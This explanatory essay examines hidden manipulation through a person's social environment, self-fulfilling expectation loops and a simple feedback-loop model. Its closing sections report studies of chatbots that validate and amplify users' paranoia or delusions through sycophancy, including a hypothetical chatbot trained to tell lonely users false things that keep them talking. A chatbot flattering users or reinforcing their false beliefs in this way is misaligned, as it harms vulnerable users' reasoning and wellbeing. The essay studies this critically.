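# Hidden manipulation through a person's social environment, and how to guard against it

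## What hidden manipulation is

Manipulation influences a person's beliefs or actions by bypassing or weakening their reasoning instead of giving them good reasons. It is hidden when that person, the target, does not know its aim, source or method. Most accounts describe two people in conversation, but a manipulator can also work through the target's social environment, which is the people the target deals with and what they believe about the target. Much of the pressure then comes from people who do not know they are applying it.

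For example, Ruth starts a new job, and in her first week Colin, at the next desk, tells her that the rest of the team argued against hiring her. This is false; the team had no opinion of her. Ruth becomes careful. She eats alone, keeps her answers short and stops asking for help. Her colleagues get the impression that she doesn't like them, and after she turns down a few lunch invitations, they stop inviting her. Ruth notices this too. Colin does nothing more, and by the end of the month she has plenty of evidence for what he told her. Nearly all of it is real, because her colleagues are in fact cool towards her, but she doesn't know that her own wariness made them so.

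Ruth's wariness makes her colleagues cooler, and their coolness makes her warier. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens what began it. Each round is larger than the last in an amplifying loop and smaller in a damped one, so in a damped loop the disturbance dies out. That would happen here if one friendly colleague kept asking Ruth to lunch until she came. Which kind of loop develops depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Psychologists have tested how often expectations really bring about the behaviour they predict.

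Ruth's best way out is an independent contact, someone whose view of events does not come from the manipulator or from her other contacts. Six colleagues who formed their opinion of her together over lunch offer only one view, but someone from another department who sat in on the hiring meeting could independently tell her that nobody argued against her.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

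Colin could instead have told Ruth that the team lost two people in the spring, that it is slow to warm to replacements, and that she could ask the manager about it. That would have been rational persuasion, because he would have given her reasons that she could examine and reject. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) counts open incentives as persuasion too, since someone offered overtime pay can still decide that they would rather have the evening off.

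Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives. A manager who threatened to end Ruth's probation if she ate with the team would be coercing her. She could still reason clearly and explain exactly why she ate alone. According to Susser and colleagues, people feel used after being coerced and played after being manipulated.

Deception means causing a false belief, as Colin's remark plainly does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues agree, and add that a manipulator can also use true statements. For example, two of the eight team members might have preferred another candidate but praised Ruth since. If Colin told her only about their original preference, she would be just as wary, even though his statement was true.

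Nudging changes the setting in which people choose, without forbidding any option or greatly changing what it costs. A seating plan that puts Ruth's desk far from the kitchen would be a nudge. Defenders of nudges point out that every office needs some seating plan, so some influence is unavoidable. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative when people could not reasonably guess its purpose. Smokers, for example, roughly understand why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. If the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid officials to put them there, to move people from smoking to drinking, smokers would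 rightly feel manipulated by the same pictures.

Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for giving reasons, while Akbulut and colleagues use it for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, including manipulation. A finding that a system is "persuasive" may therefore cover both reason-giving and manipulation.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence because, they argue, only an influence that a person does not notice or does not understand can steer her without her taking part in the decision. If Ruth knows that Colin wants her to keep away from the team, she can weigh his wish with everything else, and the decision is still her own. Their example is someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade martinis in front of her, and she gives in even though she sees what they are doing. On this view,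 they have not manipulated her. In the other version, friends who want her sober post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. She stays sober for what she takes to be her own reasons, and those friends have manipulated her, even though she agrees with the result.

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his counterexamples, a father tells his daughter all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she still cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that if the daughter could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it implies that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are not manipulation when they are done openly, and most people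 would say that they are.

Another of Klenk's cases, which he takes from Krstić and Saville, works entirely through what people believe about each other. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew that the promise was a trick. The propagandists hoped that white soldiers would not realize this, and even a soldier who was not racist could suspect that his comrades were. Trust broke down, and according to Klenk the army withdrew the African American units. The promise could work without the African American soldiers believing it, because it only had to make others unsure of them.

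Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's flattery doesn't count as manipulation when the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman did exactly the same thing. It would also mean that targets could prevent manipulation by being more alert. This comes close to blaming those who fail, and makes it tempting to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is influence that is careless of the target's reasons. The manipulator picks a method because it will work, regardless of whether it shows the target any reason she actually has. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. A drawback of this definition is its breadth. It may count coercion as a kind of manipulation, along with steering small children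 by whatever method works. Klenk accepts this because he does not use the word "manipulation" as a condemnation.

Robert Noggle focuses instead on the mental state the manipulator tries to produce. In his 1996 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by causing a false belief or guilt out of proportion to the offence. Philosophers now call this inducing a faulty mental state. The account doesn't easily cover pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may believe nothing false. Noggle's 2025 version therefore covers mistakes in general, including acting against one's own better judgement. Philosophers still disagree about whether pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

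If Colin invented his remark to keep Ruth to himself, all three views count it as manipulation, but for different reasons. For Susser and colleagues, it is manipulation because Ruth heard the remark but missed its purpose. On their view, if she had found Colin out within the hour, he would only have attempted to manipulate her. For Klenk, his act would be manipulative either way. Noggle's view fits the first week best, when Ruth has a false belief and an unfounded suspicion. By the end of the month, her belief that her colleagues are cool toward her is true and her unease fits the facts. She is mistaken only about the cause, so if a friend tells her that she is imagining things, she will know that the friend is wrong.

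Suppose instead that Colin had misheard some gossip and meant to warn her kindly. He has no hidden purpose, he is trying to give her a reason, and he believes what he tells her, so it is hard to call him a manipulator on any of the three views. The loop still runs, so its existence is poor evidence that anyone meant to start it.

The colleagues are harder to classify. In an example by Joel Rudinow, retold in the encyclopedia, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is a danger to himself. The psychiatrist on duty does not believe it, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man tampers with the officer's beliefs, but he influences the psychiatrist only by changing her situation. Philosophers have no settled account of this difference. Ruth's colleagues fall somewhere between the officer and the psychiatrist. Colin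 told them nothing, but he changed their situation by changing Ruth, and they wrongly concluded on their own that she dislikes them.

Someone who has to protect Ruth can leave the definition open and ask separately whether she knows who the influence comes from, what it is for, and how it works. She may know one of these and be wrong about the others. For example, she knows that Colin made the remark, but she mistakes her colleagues' coolness for independent confirmation of it.

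### Harm to reasoning and harm to interests

Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to the target's reasoning, and they argue that manipulation always involves it because manipulation aims to subvert the target's deliberation. Outcome harm occurs only if the influence changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Ruth suffers process harm in her first week. The outcome harm comes later, when she makes mistakes that a colleague would have caught if she had asked, and fails her probation. Her manager will be able to cite real mistakes, and Colin's remark won't be in her file.

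The first harm can occur without the second. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend probably did right on balance, but an honest way would have been better. People who try to help often face this problem. If a friend of Ruth's invents a compliment from a colleague to get her back to the lunch table, it may well work, but her view of the office will then be based on two falsehoods.

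The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that process harm amounts to much. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign. Her critics reply that false information makes people less able to achieve their goals, even if they choose freely. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* supports the critics' view and ranks the damage to autonomy above any economic loss. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason to object to manipulation even for readers who don't value autonomy. Manipulation replaces a person's own choice with that of an outsider who usually knows less about her life, just as Colin does not know what Ruth needs from her colleagues.

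### Manipulation without intent

Many philosophers have held that manipulation requires intentions, which Colin has but a recommender system or a chatbot may not. The requirement is doubtful even for people. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and who makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) imagines an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that interest users, measuring interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda to everyone, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer never intended this, so it is hard to call them the manipulator. But dropping intention from the definition of manipulation makes it too broad. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles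 the former partner he used to drink with, and feels a sudden craving. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him.

Under the proposed repair, a behaviour counts as manipulation if it tends to influence people by bypassing their reasoning and occurs partly because it has that tendency. The propaganda qualifies, since it is shown because it keeps people watching. The stranger's face does not, since its effect on Daniel plays no part in why it looks the way it does. Klenk reaches a similar position by appealing to function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers in, whatever any one designer intended. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care.

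The condition about explanation is the most useful of these for judging a system, because it gives an evaluator something to look for. Suppose a companion chatbot, rather than Colin, tells Ruth that her colleagues argued against her. If training favoured such remarks because lonely users talk for longer, the chatbot is manipulating her, whether or not it has intentions. If the remark was a stray error, it isn't manipulation, though the effect on Ruth may be just as bad. The conversation looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to find out what the training rewarded, or whether similar remarks turn up across many users. Klenk concedes that his test still needs a workable method of measurement, and that a loose version could classify all generative AI as manipulative.

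### What makes an agent capable of it

To do deliberately what happened to Ruth, a person or system must know about the target, be patient, and be able to reach the people around her.

A manipulator who knows the target can tell where the target's judgement is weak. Colin could guess that a newcomer worries about whether people want her there. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance supplies such knowledge on a large scale. They cite a leaked 2017 Facebook document which, according to an Australian newspaper, described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the newspaper's report misleading and said it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. Having such knowledge does not guarantee that someone can use it effectively.

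Patience matters because a loop takes time to complete. Colin's remark had little effect on the day he made it, and a manipulator who kept repeating it would have given Ruth a reason to wonder about him. Software can easily wait, provided it keeps a memory of the person between conversations.

A manipulator can have direct access to many people. Sunstein's *Manipulation* recounts that in 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, to see whether the emotions they expressed would change. Facebook did this without writing to any of them. Few manipulators have that kind of access, but Colin's case shows that they may not need it. His remark affected the team through Ruth's own behaviour, though he never spoke to them about her. A chatbot that talks to only one person can affect that person's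 friends and colleagues in the same way.

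## How expectations about other people come true

Ruth's month could have gone the same way in an office without Colin if she had arrived expecting people to dislike her. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone acts on a false belief, and the action produces the behaviour that makes the belief true. They can then cite what happened as proof that they were right from the start. These loops occur in ordinary social life, so a manipulator like Colin only has to supply the belief.

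### Expectations about strangers

Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid (1977), in *Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior*, paired 51 male students with 51 female students they had never met, and each pair talked for ten minutes over an audio link. Before the conversation, each man received a photograph that he believed showed his partner but that actually showed another woman, either attractive or unattractive. The women knew nothing about the photographs. Judges who heard only the women's side of the recordings rated the women as friendlier, more likeable and more sociable when their partners expected someone attractive. The review *Eighty phenomena about the self* gives the usual explanation that the men spoke more warmly when they expected an attractive partner, and the women responded with similar warmth.

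Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, tested whether such an effect outlasts the encounter. They put 108 male students into groups of three. One man in each group, the target, played a reaction-time game against a second, who had first read a questionnaire that he believed the target had filled in but that the researchers had written. Half of the questionnaires described a cruel, aggressive lover of contact sports, and the other half a kind and rather passive man who wrote poetry. The players took turns controlling a "noise weapon" with six levels, which they could use to distract each other. Of the men who expected a hostile opponent, 11 of 18 (61 per cent) chose settings that averaged in the upper half of the range, against 5 of 18 (28 per cent) of those who expected a gentle one. The targets with the hostile label also chose higher settings, averaging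 about 4.0 on the six-point scale, against about 3.1 for the other targets. Their opponents then rated the men with the hostile label as more aggressive by nature, apparently without allowing for their own part in it.

Each target then played the third man, who had heard nothing about him. Before and after the first game, Snyder and Swann had encouraged half of the targets to think that their noise settings showed what kind of person they were, and the other half to see the settings as a reaction to the opponent. In the first group, men whom the first opponent had thought hostile chose an average noise setting of 4.3 against the new opponent, compared with 2.7 for the supposedly gentle men. The difference appeared in the opening block, before the new opponent had used the noise weapon. In the second group, the false label no longer made a reliable difference.

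This is the closest laboratory match to what happened between Ruth and her team, because a false belief about someone affected how others treated and judged him, though he had never heard it. But the experiment was small, with nine targets in each combination of label and explanation, and it used a competitive game in which retaliating is the obvious move. Snyder and Swann wrote that some targets "had become truly hostile persons", which is far more than a second round of the same game, minutes later, can show.

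Outside the laboratory, the effects are usually modest. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed more than three decades of classroom research and concluded that teachers' expectations change pupils' results, but typically only a little, and that the changes tend to fade rather than build up. Teachers' expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils fairly accurately. Experimenters rule out accuracy as an explanation by assigning false beliefs at random. This is the right way to show that a belief can cause behaviour, but it doesn't show how often people hold false beliefs in ordinary life.

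People do not always treat others the way they expect to be treated, either. In a 1982 experiment by William Ickes and colleagues, students who expected an unfriendly partner tried to compensate by being especially friendly, but they continued to distrust the partner. *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986) allows for this by saying that expectations draw out behaviour that people can interpret as confirmation. A wary person may take a friendly reply as mere politeness and keep the belief, even though the other person's behaviour never changed.

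### Expecting to be disliked

Ruth's false belief was about what others thought of her, and Curtis and Miller (1986) tested the effects of such beliefs in *Believing Another Likes or Dislikes You*. Pairs of students who did not know each other met briefly, and the researchers then led one student in each pair to believe, falsely, that the other liked or disliked them. When the pairs talked again, the students who thought they were disliked revealed less about themselves, disagreed more and spoke in a less pleasant tone than those who thought they were liked. They also ended up being liked less by their partners.

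The change in behaviour can be slight. In *The subjective value of a smile alters social behaviour*, people received false feedback and then talked face to face with a partner. Those who believed the partner had rejected them returned a smaller share of the partner's polite smiles than those who believed the partner liked them, but they returned genuine smiles about as often as everyone else. Negative feedback unrelated to rejection did not have this effect, so a general bad mood is an unlikely explanation. A person who has withdrawn only small courtesies may honestly report that she behaved normally, and her colleagues may be unable to say what put them off.

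People also carry expectations over from earlier relationships, so nobody has to plant them. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* describes a telephone experiment in which researchers made a stranger appear to resemble an important person in the participant's life, whom the participant regarded either positively or negatively. The stranger, who knew nothing of this, came to sound correspondingly pleasant or unpleasant to judges who did not know which condition they were hearing.

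In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Close Relationships* (1998), Downey, Freitas and colleagues looked for the same process in dating couples. They measured rejection sensitivity, a tendency to expect rejection anxiously, see it readily and react to it strongly. Both partners kept daily diaries for several weeks. A year later, 44 per cent of couples with a highly sensitive woman had separated, compared with 15 per cent of those with a less sensitive woman. The figures for men were 42 and 15 per cent. The diaries showed that after a conflict, the partners of highly sensitive women became more rejecting than the partners of other women. When other couples discussed a disagreement in the laboratory, highly sensitive women behaved more negatively, which helped to explain why their partners were angrier afterwards.

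The researchers did not find this conflict process in men. Sensitive men's relationships ended about as often, though, so something else must have contributed to those separations. The researchers also could not assign rejection sensitivity at random, so some of these women may have become sensitive because their partners were already rejecting them. Curtis and Miller's experiment is better evidence that the belief causes the coldness, but it covers only a few minutes between strangers. The evidence that such a loop can damage a relationship over months is weaker and comes mostly from women.

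A mild version of Ruth's mistake is very common. *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby, Cooney and colleagues, 2018) found that after talking to someone new, people tend to underestimate how much the other person liked them. One suggested explanation is that people often have harshly self-critical thoughts after a conversation. Among students sharing accommodation, the gap lasted for months. If every such underestimate started an amplifying loop, hardly anyone would make friends, so most of them must die out.

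### The loneliness loop

John Cacioppo and Louise Hawkley described a longer loop, in which loneliness creates the expectation of rejection. Peltzer and Pengpid (2019) quote their account in *Loneliness correlates and associations with health variables in the general population*. People who feel isolated also feel unsafe, and they start to watch for social threats without meaning to. They then see other people as more threatening, expect encounters to go badly, and remember more of what went wrong. Their guarded behaviour makes others pull back, which confirms the expectation. The lonely people believe that others caused the distance and that they can't change it themselves.

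*All the Lonely People* summarises the regulatory loop model, in which loneliness at first acts as a warning signal that moves people to seek company. If they succeed, they feel less lonely. The harmful pattern sets in when their attempts keep failing and the loneliness persists.

The weakest part of the account is the claim that lonely people pay more attention to negative social information. Reviews often present this as established. *Decoding the invisible forces of social connections*, for example, states that feeling isolated appears to increase attention to social information, especially negative information. *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* (Restrepo, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim by combining four datasets with 414 people in all. Participants saw words in coloured ink and had to name the colour as fast as they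 could. If lonely people are on guard against rejection, negative social words should distract them more and slow them down. Neither loneliness nor its combination with the type of word had a detectable effect on reaction times (p = 0.51 and p = 0.43). The task itself worked, because in the three datasets that included the classic version, people were about 107 milliseconds slower when the word named a different colour from its ink.

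Restrepo and colleagues report mixed results from other methods. In some eye-tracking studies, lonely adults looked at threatening social scenes sooner or for longer, but another study found no shift in attention towards social cues. When participants heard the words instead of reading them, a negative tone of voice distracted lonelier people more. The null result with printed words counts against the broad claim that lonely people automatically attend to anything that suggests rejection. They may still be vigilant in conversation, since an unpleasant voice is closer to a real encounter than a printed word is.

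The evidence on interpretation is better. The printed words had obvious meanings, but colleagues who leave for lunch without a word could be unfriendly or just in a hurry. Restrepo and colleagues cite studies in which lonelier people read such ambiguous situations more negatively. They suggest that helping people reconsider an interpretation may be more useful than changing what they notice. *Loneliness as Cause* cites a meta-analysis that supports this, in which Masi and colleagues use this loop to explain why treatments aimed at lonely people's social thinking succeed.

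The memory claim needs correcting too. In *Loneliness and socioemotional memory*, Igarashi (2024) used a program to count social words, such as "friends" and "talk", in accounts by 4,095 people in Japan, who each described a very happy, a very tough or an ordinary recent episode. Lonelier people mentioned fewer social events in happy episodes, but they wrote about social troubles no more than other people did. So they seem to have fewer good memories of company, rather than more bad ones. This may be because they had fewer good times to remember, and only one of the four samples included a measure of recent life events.

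*Feelings of loneliness and isolation* reports that people whom researchers made to feel lonely became more anxious, feared criticism more and acted more coldly towards others. Experiments like Curtis and Miller's show how coldness can put a stranger off. Each step in the loop has experimental support, but mostly from different studies of different people. It is much harder to show one person going through the whole loop repeatedly.

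An observer who relies on the model can also blame lonely people for a situation they judge correctly. Peltzer and Pengpid analysed a survey of 31,447 people in Indonesia and found that loneliness was more common among people who were poorer, had chronic illnesses or disabilities, or trusted their neighbourhood less. A survey at one point in time can't show whether the loneliness or these circumstances came first. But someone who is too ill to leave the house may have an accurate view of her social life, and a lift to see friends could help her more than advice about her expectations.

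### Reassurance-seeking and stress generation

In 1976 the psychologist James Coyne described a loop in which friends' attempts to reassure a depressed person end up strengthening her doubts. She asks her friends whether they really care about her. They say yes, but she suspects they say it out of pity or duty, so she asks again. After many rounds the friends grow irritated. They feel guilty about being irritated with someone who is suffering, so they keep reassuring her, but in a flatter voice. She notices the mismatch between their words and their tone and takes it as evidence that she was right to doubt them. She asks more often, and some of the friends begin to avoid her.

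Coyne tested part of this in *Depression and the Response of Others* (1976). Forty-five students each spoke by telephone for twenty minutes with a stranger, who was a depressed outpatient, an outpatient without depression, or someone who was not a patient. Those who had talked to a depressed patient felt more depressed, anxious and hostile afterwards and were less willing to have further contact. In 1982, Gotlib and Robinson found no such difference in the moods students reported, but within three minutes observers noticed that students talking to a depressed partner smiled less, fidgeted more and spoke in a more monotonous voice. In 1983, Strack and Coyne found a pattern similar to the 1976 results when students talked face to face for fifteen minutes.

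Gotlib and Robinson's result fits Coyne's step about flat reassurance rather well, though it doesn't support the idea that depression is contagious. If friends show a coolness they wouldn't report, a depressed person who says they seem distant may be right, even when the friends sincerely deny it.

Reassurance-seeking is only weakly linked to rejection. *Excessive Reassurance Seeking, Depression, and Interpersonal Rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) pooled the available studies and found that reassurance-seeking had a correlation of 0.32 with depression but only 0.14 with rejection. Differences in reassurance-seeking therefore account statistically for about 2 per cent of the variation in rejection. Most friends, then, do not turn away from someone because she asks for reassurance. The correlation also doesn't show which causes the other, since a person whose friends are drifting away has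 good reason to ask whether they still care.

Depression can also change what happens to people, an effect that Constance Hammen named stress generation. In *Generation of Stress in the Course of Unipolar Depression* (1991), she followed women with recurrent depression for a year and compared them with women who had bipolar disorder, women with a chronic physical illness and healthy women. She distinguished events that a person had helped cause, such as a quarrel, from events outside her control, such as a relative's death. The women with recurrent depression had more events that they had helped cause, particularly conflicts with other people. Such events can prolong the depression or bring on another episode.

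Hammen's groups were small, but the main finding has held up. *The Vicious Cycle of Psychopathology and Stressful Life Events* (Rnic, Santee and colleagues, 2023) combined long-term studies and found that psychological problems predicted both later stressful events that people had contributed to and, less strongly, events they could not have caused. Being depressed cannot cause a relative's death, so part of the association must come from something else, such as poverty or a dangerous neighbourhood.

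The category of events a person "contributed to" is also broad. It includes a woman's arguments with a partner who picks fights, so a count of such events would not show who started them. Someone trying to protect her should therefore find out what the other people did before treating a run of conflicts as a symptom.

### What normally stops these loops

Accurate feedback would have ended Ruth's loop in a day, but people rarely give it unasked. They dislike passing on bad news (reviewed in Tesser and Rosen, 1975), so a polite answer is weak evidence of being liked. Good news often goes unspoken too because it seems too obvious to mention. For example, people may not think to tell a new colleague that everyone was happy to hire her.

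People can correct a false impression of themselves more easily when they know what it is. In Hilton and Darley's *Constructing Other Persons* (1985), participants who were told that their partner expected them to be cold came across as warmer than those who did not know about the expectation. Curtis and Miller's students, who believed that their partner already disliked them, became colder instead. One likely reason is that a person who is thought cold can disprove it by being friendly, while a person who is disliked seems to have nothing to correct. Colin's remark likewise gave Ruth no reason she could have answered.

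Being sure of oneself also helps a person resist other people's false expectations. Swann and Ely (1984), in *A Battle of Wills*, gave interviewers false beliefs about whether the people they were about to question were outgoing. Interviewees who were certain of their own character convinced the interviewers of it. The false belief shaped an interviewee's behaviour only when the interviewer was confident of it and the interviewee was unsure of herself. Ruth may know that she is friendly, but after one week she cannot be sure how this team sees her.

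Meeting different people gives a person other evidence about herself, provided that she doesn't keep behaving in the old way with them. In Snyder and Swann's study, targets who had learned to see their behaviour as part of their character continued it with new people. Meeting people from another department would therefore help Ruth more if she thought "I've been quiet because of what I heard" than if she had decided that she was bad with people.

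Her colleagues could also have stopped the loop by asking her why she kept to herself. Neuberg (1989), in *The Goal of Forming Accurate Impressions During Social Interactions*, had students interview supposed job applicants by telephone after giving them an unfavourable expectation about some of them. Interviewers without further instructions drew poorer performances from those applicants. Neuberg told other interviewers to aim for an accurate impression, without telling them that the expectation was false. They gave the applicants more room to present themselves, and the applicants they had expected to be weak did better.

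## When a feedback loop grows and when it dies out

A lunch invitation, a frank question or a friend in another department would each weaken one of the reactions that keep Ruth's loop going. How much weakening it takes to end the loop depends on how strong the reactions are and how quickly each side recovers. A small model makes this exact, though its numbers are only illustrative and don't come from a real office.

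### A model with two variables

Let x stand for Ruth's wariness and y for her colleagues' coolness, with zero meaning an ordinary working relationship. One round is a day at the office, and each day's values follow from those of the day before:

next x = ax + by

next y = cx + dy

All four coefficients are positive. Each day Ruth keeps a fraction a of her wariness from the day before, and her colleagues keep a fraction d of their coolness. Both fractions are below 1, so either feeling would fade if the other side didn't renew it. One unit of coolness adds b units of wariness, and one unit of wariness adds c units of coolness.

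Now imagine that Ruth's wariness stays at x for some time. Each day her colleagues lose (1 − d)y of their coolness and gain cx, so it settles at cx/(1 − d). That much coolness adds bcx/(1 − d) to Ruth's wariness each day, while (1 − a)x of it wears off. The loop dies out if more wears off than comes in, which is the case when

bc < (1 − a)(1 − d)

The left side, bc, is the product of the two reaction strengths, and the right side is the product of the two recovery rates. The loop grows if bc is larger.

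Suppose a and d are both 0.6 and b and c are both 0.3. Then bc is 0.09 and the right side is 0.16, so the loop is damped. Colin's remark gives Ruth one unit of wariness, and her colleagues start with no coolness. Over the next three days her wariness falls to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.38, while their coolness goes to 0.3, 0.36 and 0.35. After that, both shrink by about 10% a day. Summed over all the days, her wariness comes to about 5.7 units. It would have come to 2.5 if her colleagues had not reacted to her, so even a damped loop can more than double the effect of a single remark.

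The same sum applies when Colin repeats a remark. If he added one unit every day, Ruth's wariness would level off at about 5.7. So when someone's wariness remains high for weeks, the loop may still be damped, and it is worth looking for whatever keeps adding to the wariness.

With b and c at 0.45, bc rises to 0.2025 and the loop amplifies the disturbance, which now grows by a factor of 1.05 a day. Ruth still seems to recover at first. Her wariness falls to 0.6 and then to 0.56 before rising, and it doesn't pass its starting level until the fifteenth day. A friend who compared her only with how she was on the first day would think for two weeks that she was getting over it. Her colleagues' coolness climbs from zero to 0.54 in two days, so the friend would realize sooner that the problem was growing by also asking how they were behaving.

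If an independent contact helps Ruth shake off more of the previous day's wariness, a might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. With everyone's reactions unchanged, the right side of the condition rises to 0.24. This is more than 0.2025, so the disturbance shrinks to about 0.96 of its size each day. It takes about 17 days to halve, and the contact might easily conclude that the talks were doing no good. If a stayed at 0.6 but Ruth's colleagues reacted to her wariness a third less strongly, the effect would be nearly as large, with a daily factor of about 0.97. Someone who wants to help can therefore start with either Ruth or her colleagues, whichever is easier to reach.

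Real loops cannot grow forever. Once Ruth is turning down every invitation, she cannot turn down any more, so an amplifying loop levels off at a high level. The model also represents a whole team as one number and assumes that people react the same way every day. The loneliness loop has the same structure, but researchers have mostly measured its links one at a time. They can measure loops more fully in chatbot conversations, because the logs record what both sides wrote and in what order.

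### A loop between a person and a chatbot

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and writes with more conviction. These messages all enter the conversation history, which the language model receives in full each time it replies.

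The validation comes largely from training. Developers train chatbots using people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to favor replies that agree with them. This produces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each conversation opened with a complaint like Ruth's, that the user's team had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. A separate copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, more paranoia on one side predicted more on the other in the next message. The coefficient was 0.374 for the chatbot's effect on the user and 0.450 for the user's effect on the chatbot.

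These two numbers correspond to b and c. Whether the loop grows depends on them and on how much each side carries over from its own earlier messages. The researchers told the chatbot to adopt one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia, and they used the same model as the chatbot, the simulated user and the judge. The simulation is good evidence that language models can produce such a loop in text, but it provides little evidence about whether people would respond as the simulated users did.

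Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, based their simulated users on real people. They compared Reddit members who had often posted about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences with members who didn't discuss mental health. A language model imitated each person based on five of their posts and talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. Language typical of forums about such experiences increased during the conversation for simulated users from the first group, but stayed level or declined for the others. The same chatbots could be part of a growing loop with one user and a damped one with another. The increase was much smaller when the chatbots adjusted their replies to how much of this language the user was currently using.

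However, the measure is rough. Some of the forums were about depersonalisation and excessive daydreaming, so a message can score highly without containing a delusion. A model that imitates a troubled person may also drift towards a caricature of one, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

### Measurements from real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. It uses 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Some belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, and others came through media contacts. Many believed in their chatbot's sentience or in pseudoscientific theories with a mystical streak.

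A language model labelled 15.3 per cent of the people's messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and figures of speech did not count. The label describes only the text, so it doesn't imply that a chatbot believes anything.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that shrinks with each turn. The model has four pathways, which correspond loosely to the four coefficients in Ruth's case.

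| Pathway | Counterpart in Ruth's model | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | c | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | b | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | a | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | d | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and accumulated influence are measured in log-odds. Adding 0.7 on this scale roughly doubles the odds of a delusional message, and adding 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message to lose half its influence, counting only turns taken by the side being influenced.

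People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. According to these estimates, one delusional message from the person multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, but by the following reply the factor had fallen to about 1.3. A delusional reply from the chatbot multiplied the odds that the person's next message would be delusional by only about 1.7, but this effect faded more slowly and was the larger of the two from the third turn on.

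To find out whether the chatbots influenced the people, Mehta and colleagues compared the full model with a one-way version, in which chatbots pick up delusions from their users but don't affect what the users write next. The full model predicted the messages far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). With so many messages, even a small effect would produce a large statistic, so the size of the effect is more informative. On average, the chatbot's accumulated influence raised the odds that the person's next message would be delusional by roughly half.

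The result shows that there are links in both directions, which form a loop. It doesn't show that each round was larger than the last, since Ruth's loop also had both links in the damped case. The researchers also checked how long influence stayed high once it had risen. The chatbot's influence on itself was still detectably related to what it had been 17 messages earlier. This relationship lasted nine messages for the chatbot's influence on the person, and only four for the person's influence on the chatbot. A barely damped loop would produce long episodes that eventually subside, but an amplifying loop that people sometimes break off could look much the same.

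### Why the chatbot's influence on itself dominated

The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was by far the largest influence on average. For about a quarter of all chatbot messages, this effect alone made the odds of a delusion at least 7.4 times as high. The person's effect on their own later messages was that large for fewer than 3 per cent of their messages.

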